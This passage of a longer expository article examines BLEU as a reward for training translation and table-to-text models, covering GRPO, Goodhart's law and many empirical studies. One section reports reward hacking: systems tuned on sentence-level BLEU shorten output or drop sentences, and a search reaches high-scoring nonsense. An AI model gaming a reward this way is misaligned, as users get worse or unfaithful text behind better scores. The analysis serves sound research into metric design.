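Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a popular way to train large language models with rewards. It also draws several outputs for the same prompt, but it uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of output i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

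Training then raises the following quantity, averaged over all words of all outputs in the group:

min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL

Here ρ is the word's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising the probability of a word in a good output by more than, say, 20% brings no further gain. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from a fixed earlier version of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance.

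Suppose the group consists of the two translations of the medicine leaflet. Candidate A, which has lost its "not", has a BLEU score of 0.61, and the correct Candidate B, "patients should not swallow these pills with milk", has a score of 0. The mean is 0.305 and so is the standard deviation, which gives:

A: (0.61 − 0.305) / 0.305 = +1

B: (0 − 0.305) / 0.305 = −1

At the start of the step, ρ is 1 and the model hasn't changed, so only the advantages matter. The update raises the probability of every word in A, including "take" directly after "must", and lowers the probability of every word in B, including "not" after "patients should".

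The size of the effect depends on the learning rate. In a toy model that chooses between only these two sentences and starts with a probability of 50% for each, one step with a learning rate of 0.2 raises the probability of the dangerous translation to 55%. Ten such steps would raise it to 88%.

Smoothing doesn't help here. Smoothed BLEU gives the candidates 0.66 and 0.19, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. Two outputs with unequal rewards always get these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A meaningless difference between 0.30 and 0.31 therefore leads to as strong an update as a difference between 0 and 1. Smoothing does prevent groups in which every output scores 0, from which the model would learn nothing.

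A larger group can reduce the error. If the model also produces the reference translation, the rewards are 1 for the reference, 0.61 for A and 0 for B, and the advantages are +1.13, +0.18 and −1.30. Most of the upward push now goes to a correct translation. But the update still favours A, which tells patients to take the tablets with milk, and it pushes down B, the correct paraphrase, more strongly than with the smaller group.

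### Why a useful measure can be a poor target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Researchers measured BLEU's correlations with human judgments on particular texts, and those correlations may not hold for the texts a model produces after training on BLEU. Training shifts the model's output towards whatever scores well, whether or not the text is better.

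The mildest problem is noise in the measure. Suppose a score equals quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same spread, so that the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Picking the candidates with the highest scores yields better candidates, but on average quality rises only half as much as the score, because the selection also favours errors that raise the score. The problem is more serious when the search reaches kinds of text that were absent from the correlation study, such as shuffled sentences that BLEU can score as highly as good ones.

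Developers did use BLEU to tune many of the systems behind those correlations, including most of the statistical systems in the 2005 NIST evaluation. But they had only a few weights to adjust, which left little room to exploit the metric.

Tuning on BLEU can lead a system to drop words it should translate, even when it has only a little freedom to do so. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues (2008) gave a Chinese–English system rules that let it skip source words, and tuned the weight of those rules on BLEU. The system skipped 7.7% of the words in the test set, and its BLEU score rose from 39.3 to 40.1. Some of the skipped words had no English counterpart, but others did. For example, a headline about urban construction becoming a new hotspot for foreign investment in Qinghai came out as "become new foreign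 investment hotspot".

To find out whether BLEU was rewarding better English or omission, Chiang and colleagues built another version of the system that could skip only whole sentences. It left out sentences containing 8.6% of the words in the test set and scored 39.1, not significantly below the original 39.3. Because the brevity penalty is calculated over the whole test set, long translations of easy sentences can make up for missing translations of hard ones. Chiang and colleagues changed the penalty so that extra words in one sentence could no longer offset missing words in another. When they tuned the system again with this penalty, it stopped leaving out sentences in the test set.

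The same loophole can make a worse system look better without any deletion. Chiang and colleagues compared one Arabic–English system, tuned on a mixture of news and weblogs, with two separate systems, one tuned for news and the other for weblogs.

| Test text | One mixed system | Two specialised systems |
|---|---|---|
| News | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 16.8 |
| Both together | 31.5 | 30.4 |

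The mixed system had lower BLEU scores on news and weblogs separately, but a higher score on the two combined. It produced long translations of news, where its words were likely to match the reference translations, and short translations of weblogs, where matches were unlikely.

How well a metric agrees with human judges on existing outputs is evidently a poor guide to what happens when a developer optimises it. Neubig and Watanabe cite two broad comparisons in which people preferred the output of systems tuned on BLEU to that of systems tuned on metrics that correlate better with human judgments. Later studies of two other metrics, TESLA and MEANT, found the opposite.

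### Evidence about systems, rewards for sentences

Most of the evidence for BLEU comes from scoring whole systems on hundreds of sentences each. REINFORCE, minimum risk training and GRPO need a reward for each output, and the last two compare several translations of the same sentence. In Chen and Cherry's tests, smoothed BLEU picked the better of two translations of a sentence about 62% of the time. At that rate, a GRPO group of two would push the model in the wrong direction in nearly four cases out of ten. The error rate in training could be higher, because the tests compared output from different systems, and samples from a single model are often more alike.

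Chance errors largely cancel out during training, and since 62% is more than half, the model should still improve on balance. But consistent errors, such as BLEU's penalty for correct synonyms, add up, and averaging over millions of training sentences only makes the model learn them more thoroughly.

Minimum error rate training avoids this mismatch because it uses the pooled score of the whole development set, but it leaves open the loophole that Chiang and colleagues found. Rewarding each sentence separately closes the loophole, since an empty translation gets a brevity penalty of 0 regardless of the other sentences, but it optimises a different score from the one researchers report. Neubig and Watanabe note that the average of smoothed sentence scores is not a very accurate approximation of pooled BLEU. Shen and colleagues met a similar problem with TER, a metric that counts the edits needed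 to turn a candidate into the reference, so lower is better. Training on sentence-level TER gave a TER of 53.83 on the development set, while training on smoothed BLEU gave 53.48. They suspected that the difference between sentence scores and whole-set scores was the cause.

### What limits the damage

Training on BLEU rarely makes a good model write nonsense, mainly because next-word training has already concentrated nearly all of the model's probability on a few plausible words at each step. A scrambled sentence may have a high BLEU score, but the model will almost never sample it, and training can only reward sentences that are sampled.

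Choshen and colleagues measured how narrow this exploration is. They took the word probabilities of a trained translation model, chose one word as the correct one and gave it twice the reward of the other likely words. REINFORCE made the correct word the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if that word started as the second choice. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. Minimum risk training did about as well: it succeeded when the correct word started in second place and struggled when it started in third. In a real German–English model, when the reference word was not the first choice, it was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

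Exploration also shrinks as training goes on. The model samples likely words most often, so they gain probability first, even when a less likely word would be better. In the real model, average entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words, fell from 3.45 to 2.82 during REINFORCE training.

This narrowness limits the benefits of training on BLEU as much as the harm. It also gives little protection against Candidate A. A translation that drops "not" is fluent and only one word away from the correct one, so a model could easily produce it in a handful of samples. Shen and colleagues added the reference to the samples, which at least guarantees that they include one correct output. Choshen and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that this can make training unstable because the reference may be very different from anything the model would produce.

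The KL term in GRPO limits the damage more directly, by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. Its effect is easiest to calculate for a method that maximises the expected reward minus β × KL, without dividing by the standard deviation. The optimal model then multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If A and B start out equally likely, A ends up e^(0.61/β) times as likely as B, which is 1.8 times with β = 1 and about 450 times with β = 0.1. A strong penalty keeps the model close to the translations it learned from people, but it also limits real improvement. No value of β reverses the preference for A, because the penalty depends on how far the model has moved, not on whether the translations got worse.

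Developers can also stop training early. Shen and colleagues and Choshen and colleagues both used BLEU on a development set to choose the final model or decide when to stop. This check can show that a model has memorised its training sentences, but not that BLEU has stopped tracking quality, because training uses the same score.

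## Do translations improve when training raises BLEU?

Training on BLEU usually raises BLEU, though often by less than a point, and there is little evidence that people prefer the result. Few researchers have asked human raters to compare a model's translations before and after such training. In the best-known test, at Google, raters saw no improvement. Raters in a later, smaller test slightly preferred the BLEU-trained model.

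### Google's test with human raters

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a neural network on next-word prediction until it stopped improving and then refined it with reinforcement learning. They thought BLEU unsuitable for single sentences, so they used a relative of it that they called GLEU, which counts all n-grams of one to four words together:

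precision = matching n-grams / n-grams in the candidate

recall = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

GLEU = the smaller of the two

On whole test sets, GLEU correlated well with BLEU. Like BLEU, it does not measure meaning. In the tablets example, the dangerous Candidate A matches 20 of the reference's 30 n-grams, so its GLEU is 0.67. Candidate B, the correct paraphrase, matches four and has a GLEU of 0.13.

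The refinement raised BLEU for French but hardly changed it for German. The single-model figures are averages over eight models.

| System | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French, eight models combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, eight models combined | 26.20 | 26.30 |

Raters fluent in both languages then scored English-to-French translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The combined system averaged 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it. The raters gave the best phrase-based system 3.87 and the human translations 4.82, so they could tell systems apart when the difference was large.

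Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 points might be too slight for people to notice, and BLEU might not match perceived quality. The experiment can't distinguish between these. If the two systems' ratings for the same sentence differed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 0.09, so the raters could easily have missed a real gain of 0.05. The second explanation is plausible too. According to 2024 estimates by Kocmi and colleagues, judges agree with a BLEU lead of 0.78 points only about 60% of the time.

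Part of the BLEU gain could also be achieved by adjusting how the model searches for a translation, which takes less computation than reinforcement learning. On the English–French development set, with the simplest search for the most probable translation, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0. The researchers could adjust the search to stop favouring short outputs and to prefer those that covered every source word. With the best adjustment, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.2, less than half the original gain. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model refined by reinforcement learning had already learned not to leave out or add material.

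Google's researchers decided not to use reinforcement learning in their experiments on the company's much larger production data, because they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU. That doubt was a reasonable basis for skipping a step that added about three days to six days of ordinary training for English–French, but it is weaker evidence for the general claim that training on BLEU never helps.

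### Does the reward matter at all?

Choshen and colleagues refined a German–English model with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score on a news test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

They suspected that the gain came from what they called the peakiness effect, in which training makes a model's most likely words even more likely, whatever the reward. Suppose a model computes a raw score for each word that could follow "the patient" and converts these scores into probabilities of 90% for "must" and 10% for "should". Suppose also that every output earns a reward of 1. If the model samples "must", REINFORCE raises the raw score of "must" by 0.1 units, and if it samples "should", REINFORCE lowers that score by 0.9 units. Over many samples the updates cancel out, since 0.9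 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. But a translation model seldom samples from the same context more than a few times, so in most such contexts it samples only "must", and the raw score of "must" only rises.

In a simulation, Choshen and colleagues applied one update with the constant reward to each of 10,000 word distributions from a trained model, and the average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85. They also cited earlier work in which sharpening a language model's distribution alone matched the gains from more elaborate training. Their translation model also stopped learning when they subtracted a baseline that brought the average reward to zero, even though that step normally makes REINFORCE learn faster.

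Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments on German–English talks. One model had already been trained on translated talks, while the other had been trained on general WMT data, so the talks were new to it. They trained both further on the talks and measured BLEU on a separate set of talks.

| Training | Model that knew the talks | Model new to the talks |
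|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Next-word training on the references | – | 29.38 |

The constant reward barely raised BLEU in either case. For the model new to the talks, it sharpened the distribution more than any other method in the table, but the score fell during training, and a learning rate ten times lower raised it by only about 0.1 points. Sharpness alone therefore can't explain the 6.7-point gain from minimum risk training. It may still have contributed, because REINFORCE scored higher on the new material when the model sampled from a sharper distribution (23.82) than from its ordinary one (22.62).

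The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Choshen and colleagues refined their model on the same kind of text it had already learned from, where even an informative reward can bring little improvement. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found only small gains in that situation, at most about half a point. With a BLEU reward, however, a model can learn the vocabulary and style of unfamiliar text.

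Using BLEU as a reward is a roundabout way to raise the score when references are available, since next-word training on the same references gave a higher score than any of the rewards Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested. They think reinforcement learning is mainly useful when developers have ratings of translations but no references, and they used BLEU only to simulate such ratings. They did not ask people to judge the output, so even the rise from 20 to 27 BLEU points doesn't prove that the translations were better.

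### BLEU compared with rewards for meaning

If BLEU is a poor reward because it ignores meaning, a reward that measures meaning should give better translations. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) compared smoothed BLEU with BLEURT, a neural network that predicts human ratings, on translation into English from four languages. The model produced ten candidates for each source sentence, and training raised the probability of the highest-reward candidate relative to the lowest.

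| Source language | BLEU before | After BLEU training | After BLEURT training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 |

Crowdworkers then compared pairs of translations from German, Russian and Japanese. For each pair of models, they judged 50 sentences per language on adequacy, fluency and coverage (how much of the source's content the translation kept). Three workers judged each sentence, and the majority decided. The combined results below show the percentage of wins for the first and the second model. The remaining votes were ties.

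| Models compared | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-trained and original | 26–16 | 21–17 | 22–16 |
| BLEURT-trained and original | 24–22 | 21–21 | 23–17 |
| BLEURT-trained and BLEU-trained | 27–23 | 23–23 | 25–22 |

According to the abstract, BLEURT training improves adequacy and coverage. The votes support this weakly, at least for adequacy, where the BLEURT-trained model beat the original by only two percentage points. The BLEU-trained model had the largest margin in the table and also beat the original on all three criteria. Its output differed from the original's by an average of 3.4 words or word pieces per sentence, compared with 7.1 for the BLEURT-trained model.

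None of these margins is large enough to be convincing. With at most 150 sentences in each comparison, 26% to 16% is about 39 wins to 24, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 8% of the time. The results are also inconsistent, because the BLEURT-trained model beat the BLEU-trained one directly but did less well against the original. The rating method may have helped BLEU somewhat. Most workers could not be expected to know the source language, so they judged each translation against the same kind of reference that BLEU uses.

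The Japanese results are more informative about BLEU as a measure. BLEURT training lowered BLEU by eight points, a loss that would normally make a developer abandon the model, but the raters hardly noticed a difference. They preferred the original model for adequacy by 29% to 26%, and the BLEURT-trained model by two percentage points on each of the other criteria.

Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They considered 25 better than the original model's translations, 10 about as good and 5 worse. But they chose these cases for their large BLEURT gains, so the proportions don't apply to the model's output in general.

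Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, found clearer evidence for a reward based on meaning. Their reward, SimiLe, represents each sentence as a list of 300 numbers, the average of the lists for its word pieces. A network learned the word pieces' lists from nearly 17 million pairs of paraphrases, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. SimiLe compares the candidate's list with the reference's and lowers the score if the two sentences differ in length.

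The researchers used minimum risk training on fairly small models that translated Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English. Translators then scored 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well each conveyed the information in the reference. In every language except Turkish, the models trained on SimiLe scored higher than both the BLEU-trained models and those with ordinary training.

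Training with SimiLe as the reward also raised BLEU more than training with BLEU as the reward did. For German, BLEU rose from 27.52 to 27.92 with the BLEU reward and to 28.56 with SimiLe. For Czech, it rose from 17.02 to 17.38 with the BLEU reward and to 17.60 with SimiLe.

BLEU was the measure in both cases, so a mismatch between BLEU and human judgement can't explain this. Wieting and colleagues think the reason is that BLEU is hard to learn from. It gives no credit for synonyms, so a model can't improve gradually through translations that come closer in meaning, and many different candidates get the same score. Shu and colleagues also found that smoothed BLEU could not rank their ten candidates, which often differed only in a few words that did not match the reference. Some of the disappointing results of BLEU training may therefore come from a weak training signal rather than from models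 exploiting the metric.

Without its length penalty, SimiLe let models write long sentences, often with repeated words. When the researchers penalised only output that was too long, the reward favoured short sentences, so they finally penalised any difference in length. Repetition remained a serious problem in Turkish, where the original model was the weakest of the four. The researchers suspected that SimiLe works only if a model already translates reasonably well.

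### Signs of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. In the clearest case from ordinary use of BLEU, developers noticed that statistical systems tuned with pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO) produced translations that were too short. PRO takes pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence and adjusts the system's weights to favour the one with the higher smoothed BLEU. Developers had turned to methods like PRO because they can handle thousands of weights, while Och's earlier minimum error rate training can handle only a few.

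Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, looked for the cause in Arabic–English systems. They compared PRO with another tuning method, MIRA, and ran each with a sentence-level score and with BLEU on pooled counts. The figures are output length divided by reference length on the tuning sentences. The last two columns swap the two sets of talks used as tuning and test data.

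| Method and target | NIST texts | Talks | Talks, sets exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, sentence scores | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| PRO, pooled BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA, sentence scores | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| MIRA, pooled BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |

Both methods produced short output when optimizing sentence-level scores and output of nearly the right length when optimizing pooled BLEU, so most of the problem came from the score being optimized. One cause was add-one smoothing. If neither candidate has a matching 4-gram, a nine-word candidate gets a 4-gram precision of 1/7 and a six-word candidate gets 1/4, so the shorter one receives more undeserved credit. The brevity penalty is the same as in ordinary BLEU, so it no longer offsets the inflated precisions. When Nakov and colleagues also added one word to the reference length in the penalty, PRO's length ratios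 rose to between 0.987 and 0.991.

The other cause was that a sentence-level score ignores the total length of the text. For a single sentence, running slightly over the reference's length can lower the score more than falling slightly short. Small omissions then add up over the whole test set.

As intended, PRO with sentence scores gave a higher average sentence score than PRO with pooled BLEU on all three tuning sets. For the talks with the sets exchanged, for example, the averages were 31.35 and 30.73. But pooled BLEU, the score that researchers report, was slightly lower on the same sentences, at 26.08 against 26.15. This is a mild form of reward hacking, in which one version of BLEU rises at the expense of another. Nakov and colleagues did not ask people to rate the translations, so the effect of the missing words on quality is unknown.

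Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) noted in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* that PRO could also lead to extremely long translations. Pooled BLEU doesn't fully solve the problem either. Chiang and colleagues showed that it lets a system drop whole sentences and make up the length elsewhere.

In a much more extreme experiment, described in *BLEU Is Not the Colour*, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2014) searched for translations with high BLEU scores, hoping to use them as high-quality examples for a tuning program. The quality did not improve as they had expected.

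The fuller study, *Climbing Mount BLEU* (Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann, 2016), started from a statistical system's translations of 52 German news documents. A program then proposed random changes, such as translating a phrase differently or changing the order, and kept only those that raised the document's BLEU score against the reference. After about 34 million proposals, the average score had risen from 19.3 to 50.4.

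The researchers compared the two versions of the first 100 sentences without knowing which was which. They preferred the original in 59 cases and the high-BLEU version in 23, and found no difference in 18. Sentences that got worse often got much worse, while the improvements were mostly slight. One German sentence said that something was also a risk factor for several other types of cancer. The reference translation ended with "a number of others", and the program's version reproduced it word for word, then added "cancers" after the full stop. In many other sentences, long phrases that matched the reference alternated with nonsense.

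The high-BLEU translations were bad partly because the program couldn't produce better ones. It had to build each sentence from phrases the statistical system had learned, and the reference usually contained others. To check this, Smith and colleagues replaced the references with random translations made from the system's own phrases. The program then reached an average BLEU of 98.4, so its search worked well. With real references, it apparently came close to the best score available by packing in the phrases it could match.

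The program started from random translations with an average BLEU score of 3.6 and raised the score to 50.2, but its output still made little sense. These results confirm that bad text can get a high BLEU score, but they exaggerate the danger in ordinary training, because the program saw the reference for every sentence it translated and ignored the statistical system's own estimates of which translations were likely. When the program started from the original translations instead, those estimates mostly got worse as BLEU rose.

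### Choosing a system with different references

Developers can also optimize for BLEU without using it as a reward, by keeping every design choice that raises the score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) tested this approach in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* by rebuilding the English–German system that had won the 2019 WMT competition and developing two versions of it. They made the design choices for one version using BLEU on standard references, and for the other using BLEU on references that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible. Professional linguists then compared the two versions' translations of 1,000 sentences.

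| Result on the 2019 test set | Developed with standard references | Developed with paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human rating of quality (0–6) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The second system scored 5.2 points lower on the usual measure, and hardly any developer would have kept it, but the linguists clearly preferred it. This disagreement between the score and human judgment is much larger than any in the reinforcement learning studies.

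Combining the predictions of four models raised BLEU on standard references from 41.2 to 43.1 but lowered it on paraphrased references from 13.6 to 13.3. Freitag and colleagues therefore used the combination only in the version tuned on standard references. They suspected that combining models favours average wording that all the models agree on, which is also common in standard references. Each version then chose among 50 candidate translations per sentence using a weighted sum of scores from other models, and the researchers tuned the weights on that version's references.

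The two tuning sets differed in more than their references. Half the sentences in the standard set came from texts originally written in German, while the paraphrased set contained only sentences originally written in English, like those the linguists judged. This closer match may account for part of the second system's lead. No one rated the system before the final tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning on standard BLEU made it worse. It does show that a developer who follows BLEU can reject a much better system. Both versions of BLEU used the same n-gram formula, so replacing the formula is not the only possible remedy.

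### An n-gram reward that raters agreed with

In grammar correction, an n-gram reward did produce output that people preferred. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to correct sentences by learners of English. Their reward is also called GLEU, but it is a different metric from Google's. It resembles BLEU, with the same brevity penalty, except that it takes the original sentence into account:

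pₙ = (R − K) / N

Here N is the number of n-grams in the output, R is the number that match the reference, and K is the number that the output shares with the original sentence but not with the reference. If a learner writes "He go to school" and the reference is "He goes to school", an unchanged copy matches three of four words, so BLEU's precision for single words is 0.75. GLEU subtracts one from the three matches because the copy keeps "go", which gives 2/4, or 0.50.

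The researchers compared ordinary next-word training with a mix of next-word training and reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers ranked the output of several systems, and a statistical method turned the rankings into scores, where higher is better.

| Test set result | GLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 40.54 | −0.760 |
| Next-word training | 52.75 | −0.110 |
| With reinforcement learning | 53.98 | 0.111 |
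| Human corrections | 62.37 | 1.565 |

Both scores also rose on the development set. The human evaluation covered only 200 sentences from each set, and a gap of 0.22 is small compared with the distance to the human corrections. Still, a 1.2-point gain in an n-gram metric accompanied a gain in human preference, whereas Google's raters found no such gain when BLEU rose by 0.8.

The task probably explains some of the difference. A corrected sentence should stay close to the original, so there are fewer good answers than in translation, and each test sentence had four references. GLEU also removes the reward for copying, which made BLEU misleading for simplified sentences. Still, among four older systems on the test set, the one with the second-highest GLEU had the lowest human score.

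A correction preferred in such rankings can still change the writer's meaning. One learner wrote that "fish firming" uses many special products, such as fish meal. The model trained to predict the next word changed this to say that fish contains them. The model trained with reinforcement learning wrote that fish shops use them, which makes more sense but still isn't what the learner wrote.

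## Does training on BLEU make text fluent but less faithful?

There is no solid evidence that training on BLEU makes text fluent but less faithful, although the worry is reasonable for some tasks. Faithful text does not add to its source, change it or leave part of it out. A hallucination is fluent output that the source does not support. The main evidence that BLEU training causes hallucination comes from one model that turns tables into sentences, and that model differed in several other ways from the models it was compared with. In translation, researchers found that BLEU training made hallucinations less common.

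### How BLEU can reward a false statement

BLEU scores a candidate against the reference without using the source. A candidate gains points for any fact it shares with the reference and loses points for any fact the reference omits, whether or not the source contains that fact. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) give an example from WikiBIO, a collection of more than 700,000 Wikipedia infoboxes (the tables of facts beside articles). The reference for each infobox is the first sentence of its article.

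The infobox for Michael Dahlquist lists his dates, occupation (drummer), birthplace (Seattle, Washington) and place of death (Skokie, Illinois). The reference gives his name and dates, then continues "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". The infobox doesn't mention Silkworm, so no system could get the name from it. Three candidates match the reference as far as "was a drummer" and then end differently. PARENT, in the last column, is a metric that compares each candidate with the infobox as well as the reference.

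| Ending | True? | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | No | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Nothing more | Yes | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | Yes | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The false sentence has the highest BLEU score. The brevity penalty cuts the score of the sentence that stops at "drummer" by a quarter. The false sentence is long enough to avoid the penalty, and it also matches "in the" and "band" in the reference. Training on these scores would teach a model to name a band even when the table doesn't list one.

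One wrong number also lowers the BLEU score only slightly. A candidate that copied the whole reference but changed the year of birth from 1965 to 1956 would score 0.87, well above both true sentences.

Next-word training also teaches the model to reproduce the reference, so it would teach the model to write "Silkworm" too. Because it may already have taught the model to invent facts, a fair test has to compare BLEU training with next-word training on the same references.

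### PARENT and the WikiBIO references

Dhingra and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each WikiBIO reference contained only information that a reader could infer from the table. Three workers judged each reference, and a majority found extra information in 62% of them. The workers often disagreed about what a reader could infer, so the figure is approximate. In a separate comparison, raters preferred the best model's sentences to the references.

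PARENT compares a candidate with both the table and the reference. For each n-gram g, it first estimates how well the table supports it:

w(g) = words of g that appear in the table / words in g

To calculate precision, PARENT gives each n-gram in the candidate 1 point if it matches the reference and w(g) points if it doesn't. "Washington" gets 1 point because it is in the table, while BLEU gives it 0. "Grateful" gets 0 from both metrics. PARENT then combines the precisions for the different n-gram lengths as BLEU does.

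PARENT also measures recall, against both the reference and the table. For the reference, it weights each n-gram by w(g), so a candidate loses nothing by leaving out the word "Silkworm". For the table, it calculates what share of each entry's words appears in the candidate in the same order, and averages this over all entries. A parameter λ sets the balance between the two:

recall = (recall against the reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall against the table)^λ

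The PARENT score combines precision and recall into a single number, their harmonic mean.

PARENT can still miss false statements. It checks words but not how they relate to one another, so "from Skokie, Illinois" has the same precision as "from Seattle, Washington". It also accepts any n-gram that occurs in the reference, even if the table doesn't support it. If a model learns to guess the extra facts that references often contain, PARENT counts the guesses that happen to match the reference as correct.

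To test the metric, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 judgements on pairs of sentences about 1,100 tables. Raters chose the better sentence in each pair, considering naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together. The table shows each metric's correlation with the human scores, first for four very different systems and then for 13 versions of one system.

| Metric | Different systems | Versions of one system | Average |
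|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| PARENT | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| PARENT, tuned on the human ratings | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.913 |

The highest average, 0.913, is inflated because the researchers chose λ to fit the same ratings they used for the test. The untuned version's 0.838 is a fairer figure and still far above BLEU's 0.478. The 13 versions of one system all wrote fluently and differed mainly in how much information they gave and how accurate it was. Ignoring the table should hurt a metric most on differences like these.

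PARENT's advantage over BLEU is much smaller for single texts. It scored the rater's preferred sentence higher in about 60% of pairs, compared with 56% for BLEU. Reinforcement learning rewards individual texts, so this comparison is more relevant to training.

BLEU did much better on WebNLG, a dataset in which people wrote the references specifically to express the given facts. Its correlation with ratings of meaning was 0.775, compared with 0.877 for one variant of PARENT. Much of BLEU's poor performance on WikiBIO therefore seems to come from the references.

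### The case against BLEU training

The main evidence for the claim that training on BLEU makes text fluent but less faithful is in Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020), *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on next-word prediction, then used PARENT as a reward. For each table, the model generated one sentence by random sampling and another by always choosing the most probable word. The reward was the sampled sentence's PARENT score minus the other sentence's score. On WikiBIO, they compared their models with an earlier one whose reward was based largely on BLEU.

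| Model | BLEU | PARENT precision |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, BLEU-based reward | 45.49 | 76.1 |
| Plain baseline, next-word training only | 42.80 | 78.7 |
| The same baseline, then PARENT reward | 44.17 | 80.0 |

The model trained with the BLEU-based reward had the highest BLEU score and the lowest precision, which is consistent with the claim that training on BLEU makes text less faithful. The PARENT reward raised both BLEU and precision, so BLEU can rise without reducing faithfulness.

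Annotators then rated about 100 sentences from each of the two reward-trained models, along with the references.

| Text | Fluent or mostly fluent | Factual | Table rows covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 91.7% | 32.1% | 4.25 |
| BLEU-based reward | 84.5% | 58.3% | 4.45 |
| PARENT reward | 94.0% | 72.6% | 4.22 |

The annotators found the model with the BLEU-based reward both less factual and less fluent than the PARENT-trained one. This does not fit the usual criticism that BLEU training makes text more fluent but less faithful. The difference in factuality was 14 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points for samples of this size. The annotators did not rate the plain baseline, so it is unclear from their ratings whether the BLEU-based reward made either quality worse.

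The earlier model also differed from the baseline in more than its reward. In *Towards Comprehensive Description Generation from Factual Attribute-value Tables*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019) gave BLEU a weight of only 60% in the reward. The other 40% measured how much of the table's content the sentence mentioned, with extra credit for rare words and unusual entries. They also changed the attention mechanism, which controls which parts of the table the model draws on for each word, so that the model would use entries it had neglected. Either change could lead a model to say more and make more mistakes. The annotators did find that this model covered slightly more of the table than the PARENT-trained one.

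In Liu and colleagues' own human evaluation, however, workers judged the final BLEU-trained model both more faithful and more fluent than a plain model. Three workers ranked these two models and a third system using 300 generated biographies. For correctness, the final model had an average rank of 1.61, where 1 is best, compared with 1.95 for the plain model. For fluency, the ranks were 1.54 and 1.87. Using the reward without the final model's new attention mechanism raised BLEU from 43.51 to 45.23, but Liu and colleagues did not have people check that version's facts.

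The two studies used different baseline models, which may explain why their results conflict. Rebuffel and colleagues' baseline could copy words directly from the table, and this may have made it more faithful. In that case, BLEU training could have made their other model more faithful than it was before, but still less faithful than the baseline.

A reward that checks the text against the table can also make the text worse if it is given too much weight. Rebuffel and colleagues combined the PARENT reward with next-word training, giving the reward a weight of 90%. When they tried 99.87%, PARENT scores rose significantly, but fluency dropped drastically and BLEU fell to less than half of what earlier models had achieved. Another option is to reward a model only for matching the words of the reference that correspond to the source data, as Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2018) did in *Bootstrapping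 Generators from Noisy Data*. A model trained this way would get no reward for guessing "Silkworm".

### Fewer hallucinations in translation

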